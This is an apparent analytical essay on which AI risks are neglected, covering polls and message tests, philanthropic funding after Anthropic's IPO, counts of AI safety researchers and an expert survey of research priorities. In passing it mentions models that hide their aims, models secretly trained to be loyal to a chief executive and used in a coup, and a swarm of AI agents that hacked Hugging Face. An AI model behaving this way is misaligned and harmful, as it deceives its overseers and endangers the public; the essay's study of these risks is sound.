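They describe three psychological obstacles. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, so a message that everyone will die may make them defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And they pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

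Their behavioural evidence comes from internet searches. People rarely searched for "AI extinction", even after leading scientists signed a statement on the subject and governments held a summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits their argument, but one burst of searches can't show that the stories would have led to lasting campaigns.

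A possible counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which affected opinion and policy even though it was about an enormous and largely unfamiliar catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that explains the film's effect, a serious AI accident could make warnings of extinction more effective than they were in 2025.

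#### The message test

The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling.

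Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24. The average for mental health was pulled down by one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

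This method is good at ranking messages because people can't give all of them top marks. But it measures only relative strength, so the lowest-ranked theme might still persuade people to act, and the top-ranked message might persuade hardly anyone. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician.

Jobs were the most successful theme, and people in the focus groups cared deeply about theirs. But they rarely connected their fear of losing them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore score highest in testing and still lead more people to retrain than to take political action.

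The result agrees with the British trial by the Social Change Lab, in which reading about extinction did least to make people willing to act. Two studies with different methods are reasonable evidence that extinction is a weak opening message for a general audience, but they provide little evidence about its effect on the few people who might devote a career to the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved members of the AI safety community, including themselves.

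#### How the argument looks a year later

In polls from autumn 2026, AI was still far behind the economy, which supports the claim that it has low salience. The polls also suggest that AI becomes more politically important when it affects people's surroundings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44% and 14%.

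Gallup asked registered voters in October how much various issues mattered to their vote. The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led the list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). EconoTimes reports that 30% called data centre construction extremely important, compared with 47% for Iran. That is high for an issue few people discussed five years earlier. The reaction fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that concrete harms move people more than distant ones, though they didn't test messages about data centres.

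Their argument looks weaker on how concerned people are. In 2025 they saw no strong evidence that fear of widespread existential risk was growing. By September 2026, after the warnings about rogue agents, 73% were concerned about human survival, and a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The polls used different questions, so the difference between about 60% and 73% doesn't show that concern rose by 13 points. Still, people evidently don't dismiss every message about catastrophe, and they can take the danger seriously while continuing to vote on the cost of living.

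Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigners who follow the advice to talk about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. This could happen if, for example, a law set up a regulator with the power to inspect all advanced models. But a parent worried about chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit, which does nothing to detect a model that hides its aims. The most popular message may therefore draw more attention to AI but direct the resulting effort to a different subproblem.

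### Do AI worries compete with one another?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

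Polls also suggest that people who become worried about one AI danger don't stop worrying about another. Expectations of job losses and concern about AI's effect on the environment both rose between 2025 and 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

But experiments on concern don't settle whether AI risks compete for resources. People can add a worry to their list without dropping another, while places at the top of that list, parliamentary committee time and donations are limited. Donations for the Myanmar cyclone seemed to compete with donations for the earthquake in China, even though people could feel sorry for the victims of both. An experiment could test for competition more directly by showing people headlines about one AI risk and then asking them to divide real money among charities that work on different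 AI risks.

### What a percentage can establish

A poll can show that many people worry about a particular risk, which is the first step in the argument that public concern lowers the marginal value of working on it. Polls do this best when the question names a more specific risk than "a threat to human survival". A question repeated in the same words each year, like Pew's, can also show whether concern is rising.

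Support for a policy is harder to interpret. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed AI development. But 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down anyway, so most of them would give up little by accepting a slowdown. A pollster could measure how much people would give up for the standards by asking whether they would accept a $50 rise in their taxes to pay for inspectors, or support a candidate who backed the standards but disagreed with them on healthcare.

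Even then, the average may be the wrong thing to measure, because small groups supply most of the money and work for many causes. Trippenbach and colleagues divided respondents to their five-country survey into 20 groups and looked for those that were both worried about AI and inclined to act. One group, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, represents about 20 million people. Its members use AI heavily but are very worried about its risks, and they join protests and other civic actions much more often than the average citizen.

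If 1% of American adults, more than 2.5 million people, each gave $40 a year to fund work on an AI risk, they would provide over $100m, even if no one else gave. If 73% of adults were worried about the risk but nobody gave, the work would get no money from them. These two cases would be hard to distinguish with a typical poll, because a sample of 1,119 adults would include only about 11 of the donors.

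## Counts of money: funding for work on AI risks

Most of the money donated to AI safety comes from a few very rich people rather than from small donations by the many adults who worry about AI. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, and most of the money it has spent came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### What philanthropists give now

A 2026 forum estimate puts that year's philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6bn, including $1.2bn from Coefficient, and the total is estimated to grow about 1.6-fold a year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models future funding starting from only $0.22bn in 2025.

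Part of this sevenfold gap comes from comparing different years. At 1.6-fold annual growth, $1.6bn in 2026 would mean $1bn in 2025, still about 4.5 times PierreChuzeville's $0.22bn. The rest is probably because PierreChuzeville counts only "strict" AI safety. Coefficient's technical safety team alone made over $140m of grants in 2025, which would leave less than $80m of that total for every other funder and for all policy research, training and advocacy. The $0.22bn figure is plausible for technical research but looks too low for the whole field.

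The higher figure may be too high. Coefficient directed over $1bn to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). In September, Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give $2bn in 2026. Coefficient had also raised its 2026 allocation to charities that GiveWell recommends to $1bn. Adding $1.2bn for AI safety takes the total past $2bn before counting farm animals or scientific research. The figures could still be consistent if some include grants when Coefficient promises them and others when it pays them. Another forum estimate from 2026 puts the field's spending at about $1bn a year, so a range of $1bn to $1.6bn seems reasonable.

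### What governments and companies spend

Spending by governments and companies is harder to count. The United States, Britain and several other countries have AI safety institutes, but Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that they have had trouble keeping staff. An institute's budget may therefore be a poor guide to how much expert work it does.

Companies mix safety research with product development. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it does its safety research and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

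Companies could be spending very large amounts on AI safety. Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for philanthropists, quotes an OpenAI estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and was puzzled that it could be so high. If a company spent $10bn on running models and monitored all of them at that rate, the monitoring would cost $2bn, more than philanthropists give to the whole field. But donors wouldn't normally pay for this work, and it doesn't replace outside testing. Adding it to the philanthropic total would make AI safety look much more crowded, even though independent testers would have no more money.

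### The money that is about to arrive

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5tn, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company also matches employees' gifts, adding three dollars for each dollar given by early hires. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half the staff take part in the matching.

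A month before its IPO, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. The fund's shares cannot be used for lobbying or political donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic expects the fund and the earlier pledges to cover about 20% of its shares, which would be worth $300bn at the IPO valuation.

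The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Olson values this stake at about $130bn, and Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, at about $220bn. The estimates differ because they assume different values for OpenAI. Olson's implies that the company is worth about $500bn, and Ransohoff's implies about $850bn.

Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three sources in May 2026:

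| Source | Calculation | Assets for giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850bn | About $220bn |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their 13% of $900bn | About $90bn |
| Anthropic's staff | An earlier estimate, raised for the company's growth | About $60bn |
| Total | | About $370bn |

If the donors spent 10% a year, they would give $37bn. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, they would give around $100bn a year. At the flotation valuation, Anthropic's 20% plus Ransohoff's figure for OpenAI comes to $520bn, or $52bn a year at the 10% rate. For comparison, Americans gave $617.2bn to all charities in 2025.

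The 10% rate is the weakest part of this calculation. In *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate in Asterisk, the political theorist Rob Reich noted that rich Americans have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370bn would produce about $4bn to $6bn. Reich worries especially about donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but never require them to give the money to a working charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich didn't dispute the average but pointed out that it can include accounts that people leave untouched for life.

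Reich also said that 10% could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save for later. So far, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give only $1bn by the end of 2026, less than half a percent of its stake on Ransohoff's valuation. *$1 billion is not enough* argues that it should spend tens of billions a year. One reply called such arguments handwavy and objected that there is little good data on cost-effectiveness.

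Much of the new money will go to other causes. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in July that a campaign among AI workers had raised $2.3m to help factory-farmed animals. The OpenAI Foundation also funds work on curing diseases.

### Did public concern produce this money?

The dates suggest that public concern had little to do with most of this funding. Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed "a lot weirder", as Berger told Smith. Anthropic's founders made their pledges when they started the company, according to the announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Pew found Americans about as worried in 2025 as in 2024, yet Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled between those years, from $40m to over $140m. The founders' pledges then became far more valuable because investors' valuation of Anthropic rose,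 from $380bn in February 2026 to $1.5tn in November.

The same products may have caused both the wealth and the public concern. ChatGPT and its rivals made AI companies valuable and led people who had never thought about AI to start thinking about it. Funding and concern could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

Public opinion is a more plausible influence on the Public Benefit Fund. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes Anthropic preparing to sell shares while the public was turning against AI. Promising money for the public is an obvious response, but two of the founders were already discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students, so the timing doesn't settle how much concern for reputation mattered.

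Funding can also increase public concern. Anthropic described its donation to the political group Public First Action as a way to raise the salience of AI policy. A researcher who found that funding and concern rose together could therefore wrongly conclude that the concern had led to the funding.

Additional funding for AI safety may well become less valuable, but public fear is poor evidence of that. Anthropic's share price would be better evidence. An AI risk that frightens people just as much but has no rich donors who take it seriously could remain underfunded.

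### How much the field could use

PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much of this wealth donors can turn into cash, how much they will pay out each year and what share will go to strict AI safety. It then compares the result with what the field could spend well. Yearly funding jumps from $0.41bn in 2027 to $6.84bn in 2028 and then stays about the same:

| | 2028 | 2033 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
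| Funding available that year | $6.84bn | About $6.84bn | About $6.84bn |
| Funding the field could use well | $0.92bn | At least $6.84bn | $14.86bn |

In 2028, the field can use less than a seventh of the money available. By the end of 2032, about $20bn has gone unused, and donors would have to save it, spend it on building the field or give it to something else. From 2033, the field is short of money.

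The jump is sudden because the model has only two sources of new money, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, and assumes that both can start giving on a large scale in 2028. If one waited until 2030, there would be two smaller jumps. The model also leaves out existing funders such as Coefficient, and its main result excludes gifts from Anthropic's staff.

The estimate of total funding depends more on guesses about how much donors will give than on how rich they are. In the model, the founders have $78.3bn and provide $3.68bn a year for AI safety, about 4.7% of their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation has $221.5bn and provides $3.17bn a year, about 1.4%. If the founders provided the same share as the foundation, the yearly total would fall from $6.84bn to about $4.3bn.

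The estimate of what the field can use is just as uncertain. It rises from $0.92bn in 2028 to $14.86bn in 2035, which is growth of nearly 50% a year. At 25% a year, the field wouldn't be able to use $6.84bn until about 2037.

The size of the gap also depends on how widely the field is defined. In the model, the field could use $0.92bn in 2028, which is less than the $1bn to $1.6bn that donors already give under the wider definition. If the wider field received $1bn in 2025 and its capacity grew 4.2-fold by 2028, as in the model, it could use about $4.2bn. The shortage of good projects might then be much smaller, though a wider definition would also count more of the donors' money. PierreChuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast. Its most reliable lesson is that a higher share price can add billions in funding without increasing the number of people who know how to spend it.

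#### Why money is hard to spend

Grantmakers have to find projects, judge them and sometimes persuade someone to start one. One estimate from inside Coefficient is that 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025, with about $47m of that year's grants per investigator. At that rate, granting $6.84bn would take nearly 150 investigators.

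Grantmaking capacity can grow quickly, however. Coefficient's technical team tripled over about a year, and its grants grew by a similar factor. One of its grantmakers judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, the team had been short of staff rather than good projects. But this grantmaker was assessing their own team's grants, and tripling from $40m is easier than tripling from $1bn.

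Ransohoff thinks that American charity as a whole could absorb another $50bn a year without much trouble, but doubts there are enough projects these donors would want to fund. That sum would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank with a budget of about $10m. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the United States already has 1.8 million nonprofits, so donors don't need to build a new system. This is a good answer for money meant to retrain workers or feed families, but few of those nonprofits could test an AI model for hidden goals.

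Funding that grows too fast also carries a risk. In 2022, a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX greatly increased the money available for AI safety, and some people left their jobs to start organisations. The exchange collapsed within months and the money disappeared. More people were then competing for roughly the old amount of funding.

### Why people can gain value as money loses it

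Suppose the field has 40 evaluators and each can check $45m of grants a year, for a total of $1.8bn. The table shows what an extra $45m or an extra evaluator would add when donors want to give $1.6bn and when they want to give $7bn.

| | Donors offer $1.6bn | Donors offer $7bn |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the field makes | $1.6bn | $1.8bn |
| Added by another $45m | $45m | Nothing |
| Added by another evaluator | Nothing | $45m |

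In this example, the extra money makes the next dollar worthless and the next evaluator very valuable. Real fields are less rigid, since evaluators can work faster or make bigger grants with less checking. Still, when money and talent depend strongly on each other, more funding makes talented people more valuable. The same applies to people who can found good organisations, because donors need something to fund.

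Stein-Perlman roughly estimates that a year's work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion times as much as one additional dollar of spending. A researcher who contributes one part in 5,000 of that work is therefore worth $10m a year. Since the nonprofits cost at most about $1.6bn a year, the estimate also implies that their work is worth at least 30 times as much as the same amount of additional spending. These are one person's guesses. The $10m figure applies to people already doing good work, and Stein-Perlman expects new recruits to add much less than average.

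Money could regain its value if donors could use it to get research done without hiring anyone. Some philanthropists are considering paying for large amounts of computing so that AI systems can do safety research, which might use tens of billions of dollars. But nobody has shown that donors could obtain that much computing when they need it, or check the research well enough to rely on it.

#### Give now or save?

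The philosopher William MacAskill favours waiting for such opportunities. He suggested that a large donor might spend about 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and invest the rest, saving it for a possible period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) argues for spending 30% to 50% by the same date.

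Carol N assumes that a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving. Someone who gives $1bn this year might provide half of the field's funding. If they invest it instead and it grows tenfold, they will have $10bn to give. But future donors already hold AI stocks, so the $100bn a year they might otherwise give will also have grown tenfold, to $1tn. The donor who waited would then provide 1% of the funding instead of 50%.

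A trillion dollars a year is far beyond any of the forecasts above, but the argument also works with smaller sums if other donors grow richer along with the saver and give their money away. In the Asterisk debate, Berger also advised donors who have cash now to spend it faster, because the best funding gaps may be filled once others arrive. Carol N suggests giving $100m to a programme run by Manifund, which published the essay and so has an interest in the answer.

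Another calculation suggests that a small part of the wealth could fund the field indefinitely, but only if donors' investments keep growing much faster than its costs. Suppose AI safety nonprofits cost $1.5bn this year, their costs grow by 60% a year and a donor's investments double every year. The donor can cover next year's $2.4bn by setting aside $1.2bn today, and each later year requires 0.8 times as much as the one before. Paying for every year, including this one, therefore takes 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $7.5bn. If investments grow by 70% a year instead, the donor needs about $25bn. If they grow by 60% or less, no fixed sum is enough.

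### Technical research or political advocacy?

Critics expect Anthropic's donors to fund technical research that AI companies would do anyway, leaving political advocacy and unusual projects short of money. Part of this prediction follows from the rules on giving. US donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to groups that lobby freely, because the law limits how much lobbying ordinary charities can do. Anthropic's matching programme also covers only ordinary charities. When an early employee gives $1,000 to a research charity, the charity can receive $4,000. A lobbying group would receive only $1,000, so it would have to do four times as much good per dollar for the employee to prefer it, even before counting the tax deduction.

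Coefficient also faces limits, because its main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work on AI, including research on whether digital minds can suffer and many think tanks outside the United States. Coefficient estimates that the projects it recommends to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the next dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. A subproblem can therefore stay neglected even in a field with a rich main funder.

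Ordinary donors have another advantage in elections. Federal law lets each person give a candidate at most $7,000 directly across the primary and general elections, so a billionaire can't simply replace a thousand smaller donors. Other kinds of political spending have no such cap, and donors may be competing with very large sums. Carol N puts total spending on the 2026 elections at $20bn.

The critics' prediction isn't certain. Anthropic gave money to Public First Action, and its leaders have publicly supported creating the option to slow AI development if rivals do the same. But people who want a pause doubt that these leaders will fund groups campaigning to stop their own company.

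Technical organisations can also do work that companies are badly placed to do for themselves. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient had given $36m in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

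In a comment Stein-Perlman posted for a friend, the friend argues that the details OpenAI disclosed probably did more for the idea of pausing AI than all direct campaigning for a pause so far. Another critic complained that the investigators could study only one week of activity and answer only seven set questions. Both could be right. The investigation gave campaigners evidence they lacked, and a law requiring companies to open their records might have given them much more. Technical research and advocacy can therefore make each other more valuable.

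### When an AI company's staff fund its overseers

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. For example, a nonprofit that relies on donors with Anthropic shares might discover a fault that halves the share price, which would also halve the wealth its donors planned to give from.

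This dependence began before the flotation. In comments under *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, discussed a policy of investing in AI start-ups and giving away the proceeds, and accepted that it works badly if dangerous AI arrives before the shares can be sold. Another commenter asked whether the safety work had made up for the extra competition the investments encouraged.

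Donors can reduce their exposure to one company's share price by selling early and buying other assets, as Stein-Perlman recommends. Selling doesn't change their outlook or friendships. Critics fear that groups whose work helps Anthropic continue will attract more money than groups that conclude it should stop, even if nobody orders this. They compare this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs, which is a problem even when the researchers are honest and the drugs work.

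Defenders reply that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with one another, and some may fund the company's critics. Governments and older foundations are also entering the field. Coefficient has become less dependent on its founders, with over $200m from other donors in 2025, according to Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy. Berger rejected the impression, raised by Smith, that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". But more donors make a field more independent only if they don't all work for the same company.

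One critic proposed checking after five years whether groups that recommended binding limits on AI companies had grown more slowly than the rest of the field. Slow growth could also mean that their work was poor, so a fair test would compare groups of similar quality. If the critics are right, an ordinary donor's money could be worth more to a watchdog than the same amount from an Anthropic employee, because it would let the watchdog refuse the employee's money.

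### Money for nearer harms

Anthropic has committed $200m to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, nearly as much as PierreChuzeville's total for strict AI safety in 2025. The company also gives job losses as an example of what its new fund might address. Public concern may have had more influence here, since most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The $200m is only a little over a dollar per American worker, so it can pay for research and trials but not for a national response.

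Some of Anthropic's spending on nearer problems also serves its business. Fortune (2026) reported in June on Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that pays people to work with nonprofits. At least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000, at least $4m in all, plus free credits to use Claude. This may help small charities, but it also introduces them to Anthropic's product, so the total is a poor measure of what the company spends on reducing harm.

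Berger told Smith that Coefficient funds work on democracy in the United States but doesn't spend more on it partly because the subject is "not as neglected". This fits the argument for diminishing returns, under which funders should give less where others are already active. The existing groups may still do little about threats that AI makes worse, such as fabricated videos of candidates.

The biggest difference between job loss and loss of control is that work on job loss could use more money. Paying $10,000 to each of a million displaced workers would cost $10bn and require no new scientific discoveries. The last worker paid might need the money as much as the first, so the value of another dollar could stay high long after AI safety researchers had more funding than they could use.

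## Counts of people, research and laws: which AI risks get the work

Much of the money donors have promised for AI safety hasn't yet paid for any work, so counts of staff, research and laws show more directly what people are doing about each risk.

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. All figures are full-time equivalents.

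### What the headcount includes

McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. McAleese calls the number for each organisation "an intuitive guess".

The method leaves out people who do relevant work elsewhere. A university researcher who studies how to stop models from deceiving users, but calls this ordinary machine learning, probably isn't on the list. A commenter who does technical safety research in academia thought there were enough such people to make the total much too low. Another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in McAleese's table. Other counts are too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks of advanced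 AI.

McAleese's estimates for past years have also risen. The old figure for technical researchers in 2016 was under 50 and the new one is over 100. A commenter suggested that the latest figure might be too low by a similar margin, which would put the true number of technical researchers in 2025 between 900 and 1,200. But part of the increase comes from the new model's assumption that every organisation has always had its present staff. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. This assumption inflates the figures for past years, so that part of the increase is little evidence that the latest figure is too low.

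80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. McAleese's total of 1,100 is close, but it includes policy staff and researchers who study the misuse of AI. If 80,000 Hours means mainly technical researchers, its estimate is well above McAleese's 600 and supports the view that the list is incomplete.

The field has probably grown since. McAleese fitted annual growth rates of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, and another year at those rates would have brought the total to nearly 1,400 by September 2026. A commenter thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, technical safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers.

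#### Did public concern bring these people in?

About 40% of the staff in McAleese's tables work for organisations that began in 2023 or later. American concern about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, so the timing fits the idea that concern brings resources. Governments account for nearly a third of the newer jobs. The UK AI Security Institute has 75 people in the tables, the European AI Office 50 and the US government's centre 10. Politicians have more reason than foundations to follow public opinion, so concern is more likely to have influenced these government jobs than to have influenced most of the philanthropic money. But ministers may have been responding to ChatGPT itself rather than to voters.

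The organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy groups have only 79 people, about one for every eight technical researchers. An extra advocate therefore joins a much smaller group than an extra researcher would, though this doesn't prove Segerie's claim that advocacy now does more good than research.

### What technical researchers work on

McAleese gave each technical organisation one main topic. Adding up the 604 people at active organisations produces this distribution:

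| Main topic of the organisation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety (groups of interacting AI systems) | 11 | 2% |
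| Everything else | 38 | 6% |

The larger figures are rough because a single organisation can do many things. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability staff. Without them, interpretability would have 82 people, fewer than evaluations. The mixed group is also hard to interpret because it includes programmes such as MATS that train new researchers.

All 100 people in evaluations work for three organisations that began in 2023: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. Other groups were already testing models, but organisations devoted mainly to evaluations are very new. A donor's 2022 estimate of how crowded evaluations were would have been badly out of date within two years.

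Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employ 90 of the 604 researchers. About 130 work at universities and 50 at the UK institute, and most of the others are at nonprofits and start-ups. The company figure is probably too low, because McAleese tried to count only teams that work full time on safety, which leaves out engineers who spend part of their week making products harder to misuse. Even so, more than half of the researchers on the list work for organisations that donors or investors could expand directly.

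### Where specialists would put the next $10m

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI safety and security. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Several of the team work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Respondents chose fields they knew well and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10bn of economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10m over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

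The survey's tractability statement comes unusually close to measuring marginal value, because it concerns what extra money would do on top of what an area already has. An area with no good projects left to fund should get a low rating, even if its past work was excellent.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
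| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized networks learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training methods | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
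| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The ranking is based on very few people's ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth. The area now in sixth place, detecting abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, is a safer recommendation because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

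Respondents may also have favoured their own work, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 named at least one area they considered both important and tractable, but people who have chosen careers in a field would probably say this even if the field had little use for more money.

The scores don't measure how much better one area is than another. The top score is about 4.6 times the bottom one, but a five-point agreement scale can't show a hundredfold difference in the good done per dollar.

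#### Where the staff and the ratings differ

Many people work on evaluations. Specialists placed three kinds of testing in the top five when METR, Apollo and the UK institute already existed, so they thought this work could still use plenty of money.

Interpretability is harder to judge. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th, but "feature and circuit analysis", which traces how parts of a network represent ideas and work together, came 60th. McAleese's count of 122 people includes both kinds of researcher. Seven people rated the importance of circuit analysis, and they disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area. Its low average combines conflicting ratings, so a donor who agrees with the higher ones could reasonably fund it.

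The clearest mismatch is in multi-agent safety. In the survey, testing groups of AI agents ranked 7th, securing them 8th and studying their unexpected behaviour 11th, yet McAleese found just 11 people at organisations focused on multi-agent alignment. Only six or seven specialists rated each area, but a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year after the survey, which makes their concern look well founded.

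Some areas scored poorly because $10m was too little. Restricting who can reach a model's internal systems got 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the supply chain got 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for such work. The fortunes that AI companies have created could pay for them. A ranking for a $10m gift may therefore be a bad guide for someone giving $1bn.

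Twenty-nine areas in the survey received too few ratings to rank, including every area of privacy and fairness. Both subjects have many researchers, so the shortage of ratings probably reflects who answered. Preventing power concentration also received too few ratings, but there may have been few specialists to ask.

### Power concentration: a few dozen people

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes how a very small group with the best AI systems could come to make all the important decisions about the future. A company might secretly train its models to be loyal to its chief executive, and those models might later run military equipment. A coup today usually needs many people to cooperate, but one carried out with these models might need hardly anyone. Power could also concentrate more slowly. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes and did most of its work, the government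 would have less reason to care what ordinary citizens wanted.

The organisation ranks this among the world's most pressing problems but knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce it, and even fewer full time. The closest match in McAleese's technical list is a two-person group that studies lock-in, where a bad situation becomes very hard to reverse.

Other people reduce the risk without making it their main focus. Lawyers, academics and officials work on concentrated power in general, and an alignment researcher who learns to find hidden aims in a model could also expose a secret loyalty. A newcomer may therefore find somewhat less left to do than one would expect from the small headcount.

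Work against centralised power may be neglected because the organisations developing AI have little reason to pay for it. An expert quoted in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that these organisations are often the ones best placed to gain from such power. Low staffing is therefore weaker evidence that the work is useless.

Yet 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now. Few people have tried anything, so nobody knows what works, and a badly executed plan could backfire. But it says working on the risk directly is probably the best option for someone well placed to help.

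The value of a new worker therefore varies greatly from person to person. An experienced constitutional lawyer might contribute a great deal, while a beginner might need supervision that nobody has time to give. Because so few people work on the risk, another good recruit could also make the next one more valuable.

Public concern doesn't seem to have brought many people into work on preventing AI-enabled power grabs. About half of Americans fear human misuse of AI more than they fear autonomous agents, and a power grab would be an extreme case of misuse. But poll respondents who chose "misuse" could equally have meant fraud or fake images, and those worries create no obvious demand for people who can prevent a coup.

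### Which risks laws and policies cover

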